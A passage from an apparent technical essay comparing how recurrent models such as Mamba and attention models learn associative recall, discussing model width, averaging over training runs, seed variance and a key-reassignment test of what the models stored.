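$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ is about 0.6 for full Mamba on MQAR. With 16 pairs, 8,192 tokens and Mamba's usual state size of 16, the formula gives 98% at width 64 but about 58% at width 32. The plotted Mamba was probably barely large enough. A model that close to its limit may have to fit the pairs into its state gradually, which could smooth its curve. A wider model might learn all the pairs at once. Plotting every architecture at several widths would show how much of the contrast remains.

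Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Suppose three runs jump from 6% to 100% accuracy at steps 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000. Their average rises to 37%, then 69%, then 100%, and with more runs it would look like a gradual increase. Averaging over distances within one run can have the same effect if the model learns to recall nearby pairs before distant ones. How sudden a change looks also depends on the learning rate and the scale of the plot. A transition that lasts 1,000 steps looks abrupt on an axis of 50,000 steps but gradual on an axis of 2,000.

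Counting the steps that the loss spends near $\ln K$, the level for guessing among the $K$ candidates, would be more objective than calling a curve "smooth". A model that learns to find the candidates and match keys at the same time should pass through this level without slowing. The count would at least connect the shape of the curve to a specific ability.

Recurrent models don't always learn gradually. Boesch and Wee trained two-layer models to retrieve one of four pairs from among many distractors, with the pairs at varying distances from the query. With the same training recipe, 6 of 10 recurrent runs and 6 of 10 attention runs passed 80% accuracy. The other four recurrent runs ended between 4% and 45%. Final accuracies don't show the shape of each curve, but such large differences between seeds would be surprising if recurrent models generally learned steadily.

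*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared how much data transformers, SSMs and hybrids of the two need to learn retrieval. The ranking depended on the task, with hybrids doing better than SSMs and at least as well as transformers at reproducing the tokens that followed a query, but transformers doing better at reporting an item's position. These results don't settle the shape of the learning curves, because a model can need little data whether it learns in one jump or steadily.

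*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes SSMs' attention patterns as smoother than those of transformers. This comparison is about trained models, not training curves. Both kinds of model use some heads to gather relevant information and others to pass it on, but retrieval needs sharp changes in attention, which SSMs produce less well.

Models can also behave alike while using different mechanisms. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested four transformer and three recurrent language models on prompts with repeated tokens. All seven gave extra probability to the tokens that had followed an earlier copy of the current token, as an induction head would. The interventions on associative recall show that models with this behaviour can store the pairs in different places.

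A smooth training curve is weak evidence about mechanism, because the smoothness may come from a built-in convolution, a narrow model or averaging over runs.

Boesch and Wee used a much more direct test. After training, they reassigned the values among the keys and checked whether the model still gave the *original* answers. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored 98% on normal sequences and 4% on this check, because it followed the new pairings. One-layer attention models scored between 11% and 17% on normal sequences and the same on the check, so they had learned nothing about which value belonged to which key.
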